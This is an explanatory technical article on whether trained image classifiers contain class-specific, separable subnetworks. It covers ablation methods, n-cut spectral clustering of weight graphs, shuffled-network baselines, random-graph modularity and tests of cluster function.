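# Modularity and clusterability in trained neural networks: do class-specific subnetworks exist, and can they be separated?

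## What a module is and how a vision classifier is built

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that do separate jobs. Image classifiers are a convenient test case because their jobs are already labelled, one for each class of image. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes might have a partly separate set of neurons for each class, such as cats or ships. Or it might use much the same neurons for every photograph, with cats and ships differing only in how strongly each neuron responds. Both networks could be equally accurate, so accuracy alone cannot show which kind a network is. Researchers have instead clustered the weights, switched neurons off, or cut out the part that serves one class and checked whether it still works.

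Software engineers and interpretability researchers both want to know whether trained networks contain separable parts, but for different reasons. Engineers want parts they can reuse and replace. *NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who needs only "cat" and "dog" and would like to extract those two parts from a ten-class model, without having to run the rest. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks compute their outputs, want parts they can study one at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) hope to inspect each module separately and then combine the findings to understand the whole network. An engineer can use any part that works once it is extracted, but an interpretability researcher also needs it to be the part the original network was using.

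### From pixels to class scores

A classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and outputs another, and a neuron is one entry of that output. The layer computes each entry by multiplying every incoming number by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant, the bias. Many layers then apply a fixed nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer has one neuron per class, and its outputs are the class scores, or logits. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

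Training starts from random weights. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the training loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over many passes through the training images. The loss has no term that rewards or penalises a network for using separate neurons for separate classes.

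A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, or kernels, across the image. Each kernel produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs, and each kernel in the next layer takes all of these channels as input. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, and ordinary layers at the end compute the logits. Since a kernel applies the same weights at every position, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit. For example, Filan and colleagues count channels as neurons, and Bi and colleagues keep or remove whole kernels.

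### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which adapts a language-processing design to images.

A language transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and treats those as tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear layer maps the pixels of each patch to a vector of fixed width (768 numbers in ViT-Base), and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also places one more vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors. The class token starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the network. At the end, a classification head computes the logits from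 the class token alone.

In between, ViT-Base has twelve blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information between tokens. Three linear layers turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match, and softmax turns the matches into weights. The output for the first token is then the weighted average of all the values:

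attention = softmax(q·kᵀ / √d) · v

where d is the length of a query. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, or heads, side by side with d = 64, joins their results and passes them through a fourth linear layer, the output projection. The MLP then handles each token on its own: one linear layer widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, a smooth relative of ReLU named GELU acts on each number, and a second linear layer brings the width back to 768.

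Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. If z stands for the token vectors entering a block, the block computes

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z
z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

The "+ z" and "+ z′" terms are residual connections. They give each token a running total, called the residual stream, to which every part adds its output. LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

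If each output of a linear layer counts as a neuron, the width-384 ViT that Bi and colleagues use has 41,472 neurons. That total fits twelve blocks with 384 neurons in each of five layers (query, key, value, output projection, second MLP layer) and 1,536 in the layer that widens the vector. Bi and colleagues considered building modules from whole attention heads but rejected the idea. Their example model has 96 heads, so ten modules without overlap would get about ten heads each, too few to have one in each of the twelve layers.

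### Why neurons do not come out cleanly

In a plain stack of layers, each neuron corresponds to one row of its layer's weight matrix, so removing the neuron means deleting that row and the matching column in the next layer's matrix. If a layer with 20 inputs and 5 outputs keeps only its first and third neurons, it then has 20 inputs and 2 outputs.

Attention needs more care because queries and keys are combined only through a dot product, so once a query entry is zero, the matching key entry contributes nothing. Bi and colleagues therefore keep an entry only if both the query mask and the key mask keep it. Residual connections are harder still, since addition requires two vectors of equal length. CNNs with residual connections have the same problem, and *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that one removal can affect distant layers and that finding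 all of them is hard. The usual fix is to pad the shortened output with zeros. This restores the length, but deleting entry 300 of one MLP's output does not empty entry 300 of the residual stream, because the other blocks also add to that entry.

LayerNorm couples everything to everything else. Removing one part's contribution changes the standard deviation of the total, and with it the scale of all that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked this out for an attention head whose output feeds only the final LayerNorm. If the divisor is S before the removal and S′ after, then

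change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (old logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's own contribution)

Suppose the old logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term then adds 0.3 to the logit, even though no other part of the network has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of a small language model on the tokens where that head mattered most, and found that setting its output to zero shrank the divisor every time. Later parts of a network tend to make up for a removed one, which is called self-repair, and they attributed possibly 30% of it to this rescaling.

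Newer work on language models gives rescaling a smaller role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that held the LayerNorm divisors at their undisturbed values. The backup parts stood out slightly more clearly, so rescaling had not created them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute no more than 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling, and argue that the compensating parts already opposed the removed signal in the intact network. These studies use different models and measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A ViT has the same residual sums and normalisation, so the effect could occur there, but its size would need to be measured separately.

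### Masks, pruning and ablation

A mask is a list with one entry per neuron or weight, recording whether to keep it or switch it off. Pruning permanently deletes the ones marked to switch off, usually to make the network smaller. Ablation switches them off only during an experiment, to see what the network does worse without them.

Some methods train the mask. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, froze a network's weights, gave each weight a score, kept the top-scoring 5% and adjusted the scores until the remaining weights performed a chosen task. They note that the same procedure can find well-performing subnetworks in networks with random weights, so they checked that their masks did substantially better on trained networks. Without such a check, a mask's performance may come more from the search than from anything the network learned.

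Switching a neuron off also requires choosing a value to replace its activation. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the damage from deleting the information a part carried about the input from the damage caused by "spoofing" later layers, which means feeding them a misleading value. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least harm. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on a sentence-completion task, that constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the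 two standard methods there came from spoofing.

The results for vision are less one-sided. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons in ViT-Base, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to about 48.7% with either zero or mean ablation. Most attention neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero. The result may not hold for MLP neurons, which the experiment left out, because their activation function favours positive values. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation. A claim that a neuron matters for a class is therefore incomplete without the ablation method used to test it.

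### Structure, function and what a class needs

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network, judged by its weights alone, splits into groups of units with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. A common score, the n-cut, adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions, such as recognising different classes, depend on different parts of the network. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) describe the relation between the two as unclear, though it seems natural that they should go together.

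A clean split in a network's weights does not guarantee that its parts specialise in different tasks. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a toy network from two halves and gave each half its own handwritten digit. To solve the task, the halves needed to exchange little more than whether each digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman set the structural modularity directly, by choosing what fraction p of the possible connections between the halves to allow. The standard modularity score is then Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which cannot exceed 0.5. Even with Q above 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of those connections exist, the halves specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum.

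Functional modularity hides a further distinction. A part is necessary for a class if removing it hurts the network's recognition of that class. It suffices for the class if keeping it alone, with the rest switched off, still works. Take an invented network with four hidden neurons and three classes: cat, dog and background. Two neurons, Ears and Whiskers, output 1 on cat images and 0 otherwise. Two others, Snout and Tongue, output 1 on dog images and 0 otherwise. The logits are:

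- cat = 4 × Ears + 4 × Whiskers
- dog = 2 × Snout + 2 × Tongue
- background = 3, always

| Neurons left on | Cat logit on a cat image | Answer | Dog logit on a dog image | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | cat | 4 | dog |
| All but Whiskers | 4 | cat | 4 | dog |
| All but Tongue | 8 | cat | 2 | background |
| Only Ears | 4 | cat | 0 | background |
| Only Snout | 0 | background | 2 | background |

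Ears is sufficient for recognizing cats but not necessary, because Whiskers is also sufficient on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of arrangement an OR gate, and they give a real example from language models, where backup heads take over when another head is disrupted. Snout is necessary for recognizing dogs but not sufficient, an arrangement they call an AND gate.

Someone who looks for class modules by removing neurons one at a time will conclude that neither Ears nor Whiskers matters for cats. A search for the smallest set of neurons that still recognises cats will include only one of the two. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the smallest subnetwork that reproduces a behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate, whereas a subnetwork whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every branch. Whether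 a neuron counts as necessary can also depend on the type of ablation. If six images in ten showed dogs, mean ablation would set Tongue to 0.6, the dog logit would come to 3.2, and the network would still answer "dog".

All of this bears on three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Class-specific parts arise in ordinary training, with no special encouragement.
2. Someone can extract a working part for each class from a network after training.
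3. Training can produce such parts if the loss rewards them.

Extracting a working module does not show that the network formed it as a separate part during training. A learned mask can find a working subnetwork even among random weights, and in the invented network a module made of Ears alone works perfectly but does not reflect how the intact network recognises cats. Training a network to have separate parts also reveals little about ordinary networks. Bi and colleagues, who distinguish modularizing after training from modularizing while training, add terms to the loss that favour using the same neurons for images of one class (cohesion) and penalise sharing neurons between classes (coupling). A network trained this way may have separate parts only because of these added terms.

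## Measuring clusters in a network's weights

Measuring structural modularity requires only a network's weights, not images or class labels. Researchers usually treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and look for clusters in it. In an early example, *Modular representation of layered neural networks* (2018), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino grouped neurons by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights, according to Lange and colleagues. Filan and colleagues note that this line of work did not check whether trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights in random positions. They made both comparisons and found that the two often give different results.

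### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues started with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), here meaning networks made entirely of fully connected layers. They represented each network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and output logits. Edges connect only neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between those two neurons, so a weight of −3 counts as much as one of +3. The graph leaves out the biases.

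For CNNs, the graph has one node for each channel of the hidden convolutional layers and omits the input and the final fully connected layers. A small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, links each channel to each channel of the next layer, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Many CNNs use batch normalisation, which divides each channel by a running estimate of its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues rescale the edge weights in the same way.

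The graph simplifies the network. Two strong connections of opposite sign appear as strong edges even if they cancel on every image, and so does a large weight from a neuron that never activates.

### The n-cut

A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group of neurons is the sum of their degrees. For a division of the graph into k clusters, X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of edges leaving Xᵢ) / (volume of Xᵢ)

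For example, a network might have four neurons a, b, c and d, with edges a–b and c–d of weight 5 and an edge b–c of weight 1. The degrees are then 5, 6, 6 and 5. The natural split, {a, b} and {c, d}, cuts only the edge of weight 1, and each cluster has volume 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18. The split {a, c} and {b, d} cuts every edge, so its n-cut is 11/11 + 11/11 = 2, the worst possible for two clusters.

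The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster. This share is 9% for the natural split and 100% for the other. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters, for which the n-cut can range from 0 to 12. Sorting neurons at random into 12 equally heavy clusters would give an n-cut of about 11, because roughly eleven twelfths of each neuron's connections would lead to other clusters.

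### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest possible n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. It gives each neuron a set of coordinates that place strongly connected neurons close together, and then groups neighbouring points:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and compute the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A.
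2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the lowest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron.
3. Use a neuron's k entries as its coordinates, and group the points with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The normalised Laplacian takes a list of values, one per neuron, and subtracts from each the weighted average of its neighbours' values. For an eigenvector with a low eigenvalue this difference is small, so neurons joined by strong edges have similar values. In the four-neuron example the eigenvalues are 0, 1/6, 11/6 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 gives every neuron the same value, and the eigenvector for 1/6 gives a, b, c and d the values 6, 5, −5 and −6. With k = 2, k-means therefore groups a with b and c with d.

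For each network, Filan and colleagues report the n-cut of the division that this procedure returns. The procedure may have missed a division with a lower n-cut.

### What trained networks score

The first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), covered MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It trained each network normally, then gradually pruned 90% of the weights over a second phase at least as long as the first. The study divided each network into 4 clusters and compared it with 320 copies in which the weights within each layer were randomly shuffled. On MNIST (handwritten digits), seven of ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all their copies. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), all ten did. On a shrunken grayscale version of CIFAR-10, only one did, and five had a higher n-cut than all their copies.

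Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, raised the counts to ten, ten and nine. This was surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, which could spread connections out. Even so, the paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The MNIST networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00 with 4 clusters, so half of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside it.

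The 2021 study replaced this version. It used 12 clusters, 50 shuffled copies and five networks per condition. It also added two kinds of CNN, a small one with three convolutional layers of 64 channels and the much deeper VGG-16. The table gives the averages for MNIST (MLPs and small CNNs) and CIFAR-10 (VGG-16).

| Network and training | n-cut before training | n-cut after training | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
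|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, plain | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout and pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, plain | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, dropout | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.70 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
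| Small CNN, dropout and pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, plain | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, dropout and pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Most of these networks were more clusterable after training than before. The MLPs were also more clusterable than copies of themselves with the trained weights shuffled, and this held for all 20 MLPs trained plainly or with dropout on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both before and after pruning. The small CNNs' n-cuts fell during training, but usually no lower than those of their shuffled copies, so the change in weight values could account for the drop regardless of where the weights were placed. After pruning, none of the 40 small CNNs, across both datasets and every training method, was more clusterable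 than all its shuffled copies. VGG-16 was more clusterable than its shuffled copies only with both dropout and pruning, and Filan and colleagues remark that dropout is standard practice but pruning is not.

Trained networks are only modestly more clustered than their shuffled copies, even where the difference is clear. In a plainly trained MLP, an average of 83.5% of a cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled copies. Using dropout and pruning together widens the gap, with 70% leaving in the trained network and 77% in the shuffled copies.

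Penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects. L1 regularisation penalises the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. MLPs trained on MNIST with L1 and then pruned had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Small CNNs trained with L2 had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies before pruning (8.05 against 10.25) but a higher one after pruning (10.75 against 9.76).

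Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They had one copy of each network and made 100 shuffled versions of it.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
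| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% |

All six networks have a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to the parallel branches in its design. Its shuffled copies keep those branches and have n-cuts almost as low, so very little of its clusterability comes from where training placed the weights.

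### Learning, tasks and classes

Training could make a network more clusterable by changing the weights many times, even if it learns nothing. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks never did better than guessing, and their n-cuts stayed at about 10.3. Pruning lowered the n-cut to 9.34, but the shuffled copies averaged 9.33. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 did not change the results.

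They then cut the set to 3,000 noise images, few enough to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout learned every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their copies, with an average score of 8.75 against 9.15. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, but it does not require meaningful classes, because the noise images that shared a label had nothing else in common.

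Other experiments varied the task. In one, each image held two digits side by side. Some networks saw the same digit twice and had to name it, while others saw two independently chosen digits and had to give the last digit of their sum. Addition lets a network process each half of the image separately before combining the results. After pruning, the addition networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies, while the naming networks averaged 8.92 against 9.04. With clothing pictures, the gap to the shuffled copies after pruning was only slightly wider for the addition task (0.41 against 0.35), and the n-cut itself was higher.

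Another experiment bears more directly on class-specific parts. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, labelled by the number of lines. If different regions of a network handle different kinds of image, the mixture should produce a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.88 on digits and 7.36 on lines. The n-cut was 8.26 when five classes were digits and the other five were lines, and 7.96 when every class contained both kinds of image, so giving each kind its own classes did not lower it. However, the line pictures are very artificial, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports lower n-cuts for mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 than for either dataset alone. The evidence that separate classes produce separate clusters is therefore weak and mixed.

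### What a shuffle keeps and what it destroys

Shuffling a network changes only the positions of its weights. A shuffled MLP keeps its layer sizes and the list of weights in each layer, including the number of zeros. For CNNs, the shuffle moves whole edges between channels, so each grid's total stays the same.

But shuffling the weights can remove more than grouping. In a trained layer, some neurons may have mostly strong connections and others mostly weak ones. After shuffling, every neuron in the layer has roughly the same total connection strength. A trained network could therefore differ from its shuffled copies because these totals vary between its neurons, even if the neurons form no groups.

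Pruning complicates the comparison further because it determines which connections exist. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tried shuffling only the non-zero weights, leaving every zero in place. The paper reports in its main text, based on a few representative cases, that trained networks have lower n-cuts than these shuffled copies too, but the full results vary more. With dropout, nine of ten pruned MNIST networks and seven of ten pruned Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies. Without dropout, seven MNIST networks and no Fashion-MNIST networks did.

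For the MNIST networks with dropout, the n-cut averaged 1.84 after training, 1.90 after the gentler shuffle and 2.04 after the full one. About two thirds of the difference between the trained and fully shuffled networks came from which connections survived pruning, and one third from how strong those connections were.

### Why sparse graphs are easy to cut

Removing edges makes any graph easier to divide, because fewer edges cross any given boundary. In the noise experiment, pruning lowered the n-cut by almost a full point in networks that had learned nothing. For MLPs trained on MNIST without dropout, pruning and training together lowered the n-cut from about 10.3 to 8.88. The shuffled copies reached 9.18, so roughly four fifths of the drop did not depend on how the weights were arranged.

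Near-zero weights have a similar effect, and the n-cut is especially sensitive to small disconnected groups because it counts every cluster equally, regardless of size. If eleven tiny groups lose all connection to the rest and the twelfth cluster contains everything else, the n-cut is zero even though the bulk of the network is still connected. Filan and colleagues encountered this problem with L2 regularisation, which sometimes gave n-cuts close to zero. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they judged that the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network. Disconnected or nearly disconnected groups probably also explain the very low scores of some shuffled copies, such as the 2.72 under L1. When a layer has a few large weights among many tiny ones, shuffling them will leave small groups that are nearly disconnected.

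Pruning often removes all of a neuron's connections. Filan and colleagues drop these dead neurons from the graph, because computing the normalised Laplacian would mean dividing by their degree, which is zero. Their shuffled copies have almost no dead neurons. With 90% of the weights removed at random, an input pixel would lose all 256 of its connections with probability 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. A trained network with dead neurons therefore has the same number of edges as its copies but fewer nodes. That should make it harder to cut, so the mismatch probably makes the trained network look less clusterable relative to its copies.

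The result can depend on the number of clusters. Pruned MLPs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of the 40 networks beat its copies, and the networks' n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33. These networks have 784 input pixels and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, so a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34 if all weights were equally large. The algorithm may therefore have done little more than separate early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within layers does not make that cut worse. The CIFAR-10 networks without dropout showed the opposite pattern, as nine of ten beat their copies with 2 clusters but only one did with 4.

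### Modularity in random graphs

Network scientists more often use a score that Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance. For a graph with total edge weight L,

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where lₛ is the edge weight inside cluster s and dₛ is the cluster's volume. The first term is the share of edge weight that falls inside the cluster. The second is the share to expect by chance, under a null model that keeps every node's degree but otherwise connects nodes at random. In the four-neuron example, the natural split has Q = 2 × (5/11 − 1/4) = 0.41, and the bad split has Q = −0.5. A graph's modularity is the highest Q of any division.

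The null model accounts for unequal nodes, but not for the search for the best division. In 2004, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that this search can find high modularity even in a random graph with no built-in groups. In a graph of 200 nodes where each pair is connected with probability 0.02, a node has about four edges. If the nodes are divided at random into seven groups, each group contains about 8 edges. But there are so many possible divisions that some division typically has about 36 edges in every group, which gives a Q close to 0.49. Guimerà and colleagues concluded that a network's modularity means little unless it is compared with that of random graphs.

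Mathematicians have since proved how large this effect is, and *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews the proofs. When the average number of edges at each node (the average degree) is at most 1, a large random graph breaks into many small pieces and its modularity approaches 1. Above that point, modularity falls in proportion to one over the square root of the average degree and stays below 3.06 divided by that root. A large random graph with an average degree of 100 therefore has a modularity of at most about 0.31. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a somewhat faster decline.

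McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing the best division of a graph with a random division of the same graph. The random division has an expected Q below zero, so almost any graph would appear clustered. The baseline should instead be the best division of a random graph, found with the same search.

Filan and colleagues avoid this error by rerunning spectral clustering on every shuffled copy. Their n-cut scores can also be converted to Newman–Girvan modularity, using Q = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k for k equally heavy clusters. If the clusters are equally heavy, the MNIST networks with dropout and pruning have a Q of about 0.22, and their shuffled copies about 0.15. The two-part networks that Béna and Goodman built specialised only weakly even with Q above 0.4, although scores for 2 clusters are not strictly comparable with scores for the MNIST networks' 12.

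Shuffling the weights therefore accounts for the algorithm's search for good clusters but not for differences in neurons' total connection weight, while the Newman–Girvan null model accounts for those differences but not for the search. A stricter test would keep each neuron's total connection weight, randomise everything else, and cluster each randomised copy. Filan and colleagues do not report such a test. The closest they come is the gentler shuffle in the 2020 version, which preserves each neuron's number of connections.

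Newman–Girvan modularity also has a weakness, called the resolution limit. In a graph with m edges, the division with the highest modularity never splits a connected component with fewer than √(2m) edges, even if it consists of two dense groups joined by a single edge. A pruned MLP of the kind described here has about 40,000 edges, so the limit is about 280 edges.

### Low n-cuts without modularity

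Filan (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which includes the 2021 study, concedes that the n-cut can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the four neurons in the earlier example form a chain of four layers, with b as a ReLU neuron. Doubling b's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one changes a–b from 5 to 10 and b–c from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the n-cut of the natural split from 0.18 to 0.07. Filan writes that such changes do not make a network more modular "in any real sense".

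The problem came up when the team trained networks to be clusterable by adding a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. To stop the training from exploiting the loophole, they reset the incoming weights of each hidden neuron to a fixed overall size after every step. The study describes no such resetting for the ordinary networks. The penalty lowered the n-cut of small pruned MLPs from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Before pruning, it lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled copies of those networks averaged 8.14, because the penalty had changed the mix of weight values in a way that lowered the copies' n-cut even more.

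Another method needs less computation and sets up clusters before training. The team randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag, weakened the others, and then trained as usual. Pruned MLPs on MNIST ended with an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary initial weights, and were just as accurate. A network can therefore keep much of a randomly assigned grouping, whether or not the task needs it. The method had much less effect on CNNs. After pruning, the small CNNs still scored worse than their shuffled copies.

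Filan also leaves open whether a single neuron is the right node for the graph. Other interpretability work suggests that combinations of neurons might be better units. Transformers are also harder to represent, because there is no obvious way to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph, or to show the same linear layer acting on many tokens without drawing it many times. Researchers have nevertheless begun to measure the weights of pruned vision transformers. Filan finds evidence that the clusters in MLPs and CNNs play some role in how the networks work, but considers that role unclear.

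## Whether weight clusters do separate jobs

Spectral clustering always returns groups of neurons, even when those groups have no distinct function. To find out what a group does, researchers remove it, search for an image that activates it, or group the neurons again by their behaviour and compare the two groupings.

### Removing a cluster and exciting it

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters of six kinds of image classifier, none of them trained to be modular. They reasoned that in an ideally modular network, each group of neurons would perform one necessary subtask that no other group performs. Removing a group should then worsen the network's performance, and the neurons within a group should respond to related features.

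They built one graph of each network from its weights, as Filan and colleagues did, and another from its activations, where the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations across a set of images. They clustered each graph both as a whole and layer by layer. A cluster can span several layers, so they cut it into single-layer pieces and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Each piece went through up to four tests:

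- Set all weights into and out of the piece to zero, and measure the drop in accuracy.
- Measure that drop for each class separately, and subtract the smallest from the largest. A piece that serves only a few classes should have a wide range.
- Adjust the pixels of an image until the piece's total absolute activation is as high as possible. A high total means that a single image can excite the whole piece.
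- Feed that image to the network and measure the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when the network confidently picks one class.

Two numbers summarise each test, a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. For the Fisher statistic, Hod and colleagues turned each piece's rank among its random groups into a percentile p, with low values for the most specialised pieces, and averaged −log p over all pieces. This average would be 0.98 if the pieces were no different from random groups. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a piece's result and μ is the mean result of its random groups. A piece scores 1 if it does as much damage as its random groups do on average, and 1.2 if it does 1.5 times as much.

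The table gives both numbers for clusters of the whole weight graph, with the Fisher statistic first. Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 row is an average over five networks, and each ImageNet row describes one.

| Network | Accuracy drop | Range across classes | Preferred-image activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
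| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | not tested |

In all five kinds of network given the removal test, more clusters than expected caused unusually heavy damage when removed. On average, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group only in the MLPs and VGG-16. In the other networks, a few very important clusters raised the Fisher statistic. Clusters built from activations gave similar results, with Fisher statistics for the accuracy drop between 1.30 and 1.89.

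The clusters did not specialise by class. In VGG-16, removing a cluster hurt accuracy more than removing a random group, but the damage was more even across classes. The entropy test also showed almost no sign of class-specific clusters. The CIFAR-10 VGGs were a partial exception, because a few of their clusters affected some classes far more than others, whether there were 8, 12 or 16 clusters. But even in these networks, the typical cluster had a much narrower range of effects across classes than a random group.

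The preferred images suggest that clusters specialise in features of the input rather than in classes, though the average effect for weight-based clusters is small. For example, Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on pairs of digits placed side by side, with the last digit of the sum as the label. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. These clusters do divide the work, but not by class, since every class needs both halves.

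Clusters might also pass these tests without doing separate jobs. A random group matches a cluster in size and layer but not in total connection weight, so a cluster could be important only because its neurons are strongly connected. A cluster could also contain near-copies of one neuron, which would respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues doubt that copies explain everything, because clustering by activations should find more copies than clustering by weights, yet it did not score reliably higher. In the CIFAR-10 VGGs, however, clustering by activations scored higher on the preferred-image test (2.34 against 1.46), and those networks were trained with dropout, which encourages copies.

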